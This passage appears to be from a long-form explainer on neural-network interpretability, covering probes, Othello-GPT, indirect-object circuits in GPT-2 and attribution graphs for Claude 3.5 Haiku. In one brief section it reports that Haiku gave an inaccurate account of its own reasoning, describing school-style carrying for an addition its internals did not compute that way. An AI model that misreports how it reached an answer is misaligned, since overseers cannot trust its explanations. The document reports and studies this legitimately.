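*Modular addition without black-boxes* applied the same approach to the gap in the explanation of modular addition. It aimed to prove formally how the ReLU neurons produce the sines and cosines. According to the paper, they do so by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

The average of ReLU(cos(x − φ))·cos(2φ) over all angles φ is exactly cos(2x)/(3π), so averaging doubles the angle, which is the step the Pizza algorithm needs. In a Pizza network, the averaged point lies at half the angle of the sum, so x is w(a + b)/2 and the result is proportional to cos(w(a + b)). A network can't average over infinitely many angles, but each neuron can cover one value of φ, like one of the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the work, this insight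 made it possible to bound a network's error in linear time.

This explains why the layer needs so many neurons for such a simple job. It also explains why no single neuron computes anything a mathematician would recognise, since a neuron's contribution makes sense only as one term in a sum.

### What "complete" means here

For these small networks, researchers can now name the algorithm, identify the weights that carry out each step and predict the effect of changes nobody has tried. They understand the networks in most of the ways a designer understands a calculator, but they can't explain everything in the weights. What remains unexplained seems to have little effect, but a proof must still account for it. The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% shows how much of a network's reliability can still lack a short explanation.

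The tasks were also about as favourable as possible. Mathematicians had worked out group theory long before anyone trained a network on groups, so researchers knew what kinds of algorithm to look for. They could run every input and check every claim. Each network performed only one task, and weight decay had removed much of what it didn't need. Even with these advantages, Stander and colleagues found that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data". Researchers can't run a chatbot on every possible prompt, and they have no mathematical theory from which to list the algorithms it might use to continue a sentence.

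## What do probes show about what a network has learned?

Researchers who can't reverse-engineer a whole network can still study what information its activations hold. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations while the network stays fixed. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that linear probes separated classes better at deeper layers.

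### A probe worked by hand

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(A·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, A holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, this reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Suppose we want to know whether the hidden layer of the counting network, the first of the two exclusive-or networks, represents "exactly one input is on". Training might give the probe the weights w = (10, −20) and the constant b = −5. When one input is on, the activations are (1, 0) and the probe gives a probability of 0.993 that exactly one input is on. When neither or both are on, the probability is 0.007. No linear probe could make this distinction from the raw inputs, for the same reason that a network without a hidden layer can't compute exclusive-or.

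The basic objection to probing is that a probe can find information that the network never uses. The other exclusive-or network, which has a separate hidden neuron for each input, is an example. A probe that subtracts one activation from the other perfectly identifies which input is on. But the network adds the two activations, so the difference between them has no effect on its output. Replacing both activations with their average erases the difference and leaves all four outputs the same.

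### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

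| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can learn the random version almost as well. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

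Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to predict its part of speech.

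This explanation also reveals a weakness in control tasks. They are supposed to measure only the probe's ability to memorise, but activations that clearly identify each word make memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that prompts the language model for the label. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if the activations make the property easy to read.

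Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

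### Removing the information

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. Any deletion can make predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

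Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

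Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found that how accurately a probe could detect a property was practically unrelated to how much BERT depended on it. For example, a probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better.

That doesn't prove BERT makes no use of information about phrases. Elazar and colleagues point out that the network may have used it in an earlier layer. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, the result was reversed, though the effect was small. Accuracy started at about 58%, and deleting the information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions.

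Deletion is also imprecise. Elazar and colleagues needed 13 rounds to remove information about detailed parts of speech, and deleted 585 of the layer's 768 directions. When they tried to remove the grammatical relation between words in the test with hidden words, the deletions left no information in the layer. BERT's accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the deleted directions were random or chosen to remove the property, so the test gave no evidence about whether BERT uses it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the experiment with methods meant to remove a property more precisely.

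Deleting too little can also mislead. After the first round of deletion, new probes could still find parts of speech in the remaining directions, so a researcher who had stopped there might have wrongly concluded that BERT didn't need part-of-speech information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

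The best-known use of probes involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, and every move changes some of those colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Nobody gave the network the rules, the shape of the board or the fact that discs have colours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

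The network hadn't simply memorised games. Black has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network without any of the games that began with one particular move of the four. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. They did the same for a network trained on about 112,000 championship games and for one with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate over all layers.

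| Probe | Untrained | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes do better than that even on an untrained network, which is the basic objection to them: they can learn something about the board themselves. But on the untrained network the nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear one, so its flexibility can't explain why its error falls to 1.7% on the trained network.

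To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Without changing the list of moves, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for one square changed. They had to repeat this at each later layer because those layers also use activations that still reflect the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

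The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the change and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, the change reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game could reach these boards, so the network had never encountered a game leading to one, yet its predictions still followed the rules.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT accurately if the discs are labelled relative to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to that player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, and its linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Earlier linear probes on the same network used the labels "black" and "white" and never got above 75%, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear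 form.

The reason is again exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Even if the activations clearly encode whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, a linear probe cannot combine the two facts to get the colour. A nonlinear probe can, so the probes in the earlier study were doing part of the computation. The study's result was correct, but the network represents the board more simply than that result suggested.

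Training would favour this code because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can use one set of weights for every turn. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that draw on only one player's moves at a time, switching between odd and even moves from turn to turn.

The simpler code also made the network easier to control. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the board and reduced the errors to 0.02.

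### Legal moves before the board is ready

If Othello-GPT always computed the board before deriving the legal moves from it, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer where their probes could read all 64 squares correctly and the first layer where the network's top predictions were all legal.

In the first half of the game, the board generally appeared in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. But editing the network's representation of the board still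 changed its predictions in 1,000 endgames, with only 0.112 errors on average. They therefore suspect that several circuits contribute to the same answer.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for such gaps without using probes. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose turns that were possible. But a coherent street map also allows the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination, and the models often broke this rule. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran across the real ones. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours.

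In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, gravity depends on the two masses and the distance between them, but the forces the model predicted did not follow this law. The formula that best described them varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

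### How can both sets of findings be true?

The two sets of results are compatible if a network can have a partial model of its world. Li and Nanda's interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board for many of its predictions, though it may also use other information. Vafa and colleagues tested whether all of a model's predictions are consistent with one another, which is a much harder test to pass.

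Average accuracy can also make a representation look more complete than it is. A probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Likewise, a model can choose almost every turn correctly and still produce a map with many false streets, because each mistake adds one.

The training data also affect what a network learns. Random games of Othello reach positions that no sensible player would, so a shortcut that works only in familiar positions soon fails, and keeping track of the board helps the network predict moves. Championship games are more alike, and there were far fewer of them. The nonlinear probe made more than five times as many errors on the network trained on those games. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, the network trained on random games also had a much more coherent model of Othello than the one trained on championship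 games. Taxi drivers mostly take sensible routes, so training on their trips does little to make a model learn the streets off those routes.

Even perfect prediction of planetary orbits may not require the law of gravity. Kepler described the shapes and timing of the orbits decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network that has learned to continue an ellipse can likewise predict a planet's next position without representing gravity, and it will go wrong only on questions about forces.

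If a probe beats suitable controls, the activations contain the property in a form that the probe can read. If changing the property also changes the output as expected, the network uses the property in the cases tested. Even then, the network may still rely on a shortcut in other cases.

### Concepts that people don't have yet

Probes also require researchers to already have a label for whatever they want to find. In the Othello work, labeling pieces "black" instead of "mine" was enough to make researchers miss a simple code. A network might use concepts that people have no labels for.

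The chess program AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, is a good place to look for learned concepts because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. A study by DeepMind, Google and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, according to The Decoder. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

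Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came to this approach after showing in 2018 that popular interpretation methods did not explain how networks work, according to ВЗГЛЯД's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review. She later gave up trying to describe a whole network and aimed to pass on at least part of its knowledge. She borrowed the "zone of proximal development" from educational theory, where it means the range of things a student can't yet do alone but can learn with a teacher's help.

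The researchers selected several concepts that were new to people and first checked whether a weaker network could learn them. This was a sensible filter, because a pattern that can't be taught even to another network is unlikely to help a person. They then gave the grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had applied each concept. The players got no verbal explanation and had to learn from the positions alone. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

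All four players were among the strongest in the world, and as a group they got better at solving the puzzles. Their comments also suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. However, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), another summary of the excerpt, notes that it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. Four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others, and a weaker player might not be able to learn from the same positions.

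A grandmaster who plays better moves has gained something useful even without being able to say why they are better, but scientists would hardly be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. Most of science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* quotes the physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

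Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model has already found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, and that nobody understands why the design works. Physicists can examine and simulate the design without opening the model, but they can't explain what the design's parts do. The difficulty is in understanding the design rather than in reading the model.

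Krenn thinks that new tools, which may themselves be AI systems, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. Physicists would then also need a way to check that the tool's explanation was true, since a plausible explanation of a detector may be no easier to test than one of a network.

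## Can a single behaviour of a large language model be explained?

A probe can show what information a language model's activations contain, but not the steps from a prompt to a reply. To find those steps, researchers usually pick one behaviour and trace it. The best-known early attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper called this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

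A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing down the other. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does much the same, mostly using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the difference between the scores the model gave the two names. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at only 79.7%, probably because the right name can beat the wrong one and still lose to some other word.)

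### Finding, suppressing and copying a name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a refined form of activation patching. They replaced one head's activations with those from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only certain later components. If the score difference dropped, the head mattered to those components. They first found the heads that produce the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on.

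| Class of heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | look back at the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | second "John" | look back at "went", and so also signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition | "to" | read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
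| Negative name mover | "to" | lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover | "to" | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. So the name movers mostly avoid a position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there.

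The three name movers also copy other names. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the five most likely next words over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that they lower the model's confidence, which reduces the loss when its prediction is wrong.

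### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it.

Wang and colleagues expected the full model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They picked out the eight most influential of these heads. Four had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the other four had attended to both names equally or favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can do without any one part.

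A further test compared the circuit with the model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the biggest differences, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's average score but did worse in the tests that removed random sets or whole classes, so coming close to that score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

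The explanation did predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave anything away, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

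They explained one behaviour, on 15 kinds of sentence, in one small model. Their explanation covers only the attention heads, but GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, and nobody had worked out what those layers contribute. They also looked briefly at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads don't attend to the names.

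### From heads to attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing behaviours in much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one next token.

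Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first replace the MLP layers with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from features that are easier to label. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. People label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

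The replacement is only approximate. For a smaller, 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. The researchers therefore add "error nodes" to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce on the prompt they are studying. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph does not explain where they came from.

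With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.5. The "say Austin" feature also receives 0.8 from "say a capital" and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.5, of which "Texas" supplies 60%. Repeating this calculation for every pair of nodes gives the full graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the parts with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes out of ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

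The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement, which may produce the same output in a different way. The last step is to suppress or boost groups of features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect on the second of removing the first. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

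### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, which is consistent with a memorised link between the two cities.

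Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from an intermediate representation of a state. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give words that weren't capitals.

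Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the company's circuit tracing software in May 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later reported what people had done with such tools. They describe the same intermediate "Texas" step, with the same kind of shortcut beside it, in Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker open model from Google. They call the graphs these tools produce "execution traces". A graph can show how a model reached the answer "Austin" on one occasion, but not directly how it stores geography in general.

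### Planning a rhyme

When asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to write most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one word at a time could do.

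When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the line changed to lead up to "habit". They could make the line end in "green" by injecting a feature for that word, but only at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which set up the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

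Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation caused a particular later word and also shaped the words in between so that the later word fit.

The first test involved a very short plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold corrected many of the mistakes. Even models that did badly had some of these features, so part of the mechanism was present before the ability was reliable.

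With couplets, the models met the first condition but mostly not the second. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest model. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The graphs suggest this is because features for "near the end of a line", active late in the second line, make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it needs. The models often did what Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do. In a small minority of couplets, though, the largest Qwen model seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

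The two results don't contradict each other, since they came from different models and different tests. The evidence supports the claim that Haiku planned its rhymes in some poems, but the Qwen result makes it unsafe to say that language models in general do.

### Adding 36 and 59

People usually add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and adding the tens. Haiku uses parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives somewhere near 92. Another finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

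The model needs the table for the same reason that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose a single feature detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input would be one amount for the first number plus another for the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same first numbers and the same second numbers. A feature that responds to both of the first two sums must therefore also respond to at least one of the others, which equal 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues found features that provide it by responding to particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

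Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, but left its estimate of the answer's size mostly intact. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though adding 6 and 6 would suggest 92, so the account isn't exact.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, with the carried 1, but the graph showed no such procedure. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition through a separate process. The school method is correct and gives 95, so nobody could have told from the conversation that the model had not used it.

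The addition features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

One trace covers one sum, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The pattern held, but it may not be the best description of what the model does. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the Clock algorithm in small networks. They warn that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, making a smooth rotation look like a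 table of cases. Ameisen and colleagues see the features as largely consistent with a version of the Clock, though some, such as those for answers that begin with certain digits, don't fit it.

Goodfire's account of how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11 also differed from that of an earlier study. It was more piecemeal, with some features responding only to years ending close to 11. One feature promoted even numbers after odd years, which does not help with the task.

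### About one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate depends on their own judgement of what is satisfying, and it doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of what Haiku does. The published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

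Sometimes the error nodes prevent an explanation. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to search for passwords. Almost all the nodes in the graph at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

In other cases the cause is a feature that stayed inactive, and graphs normally omit inactive features. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active by default in conversations, and familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, one has to know why these features were off. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Without such a pair, finding the relevant inactive feature among millions is much harder.

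Features can also be too specific to support a general explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. They had to group related features by hand, which remains slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the grouping. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also take images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

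### Why does the model look there?

The largest gap comes from fixing the attention patterns. A graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It omits the more interesting step, in which an induction head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already explained this step in small transformers, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

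The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same gap. It shows that Haiku answers "B" because a feature marks the text after "B" as the answer, but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

Several groups have since tried to fill this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. A team at Fudan University built replacement models that cover attention as well as MLP layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the team's graphs available for an open model with 1.7 billion weights.

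Attention is also central to a later case study of Haiku. When a text has lines of a fixed width, a model continuing it must predict when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Haiku represents the number of characters written so far as a position along a curve. Attention heads then "twist" such curves to estimate how much room is left. The paper describes both the geometric shape and the separate features into which a transcoder divides it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an independent follow-up, compared several open models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

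In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". They propose splitting the match between two tokens into a few interpretable components, with attention high when the same features are present in both. Wang and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2022, when they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

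## Why do many researchers think single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Attribution graphs trace features instead of neurons because many researchers think a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

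To find out what the neuron was looking for, the researchers used a program that adjusts an image until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic. (Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron in 2026, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.)

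Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can consider the pairs separately. Even so, after thousands of hours of looking at neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron was understandable.

Olah and colleagues also found a case where the mixing looked useful to the network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. It had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing didn't come from an inability to tell them apart. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, later layers can still distinguish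 them.

### Labelling 307,200 neurons

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, such as "references to movies, characters and entertainment", based on the texts that most strongly activated it. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

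*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the explanations scored only 0.15 on average and that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI said in its summary of the work that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

People often quote a different figure from this work, that the researchers could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons. That is the share that scored above about 0.7. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that a score of 0.718 beats roughly 98.5% of the neurons, which leaves about 1.5% above it. About 0.6% of the neurons reached 0.8.

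A score of 0.7 is also a looser standard than it sounds. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 100 words contains "stop" twice, once after "don't" and once elsewhere, and GPT-4's explanation is just "the word stop". One of the two predicted activations doesn't occur, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations is still 0.70.

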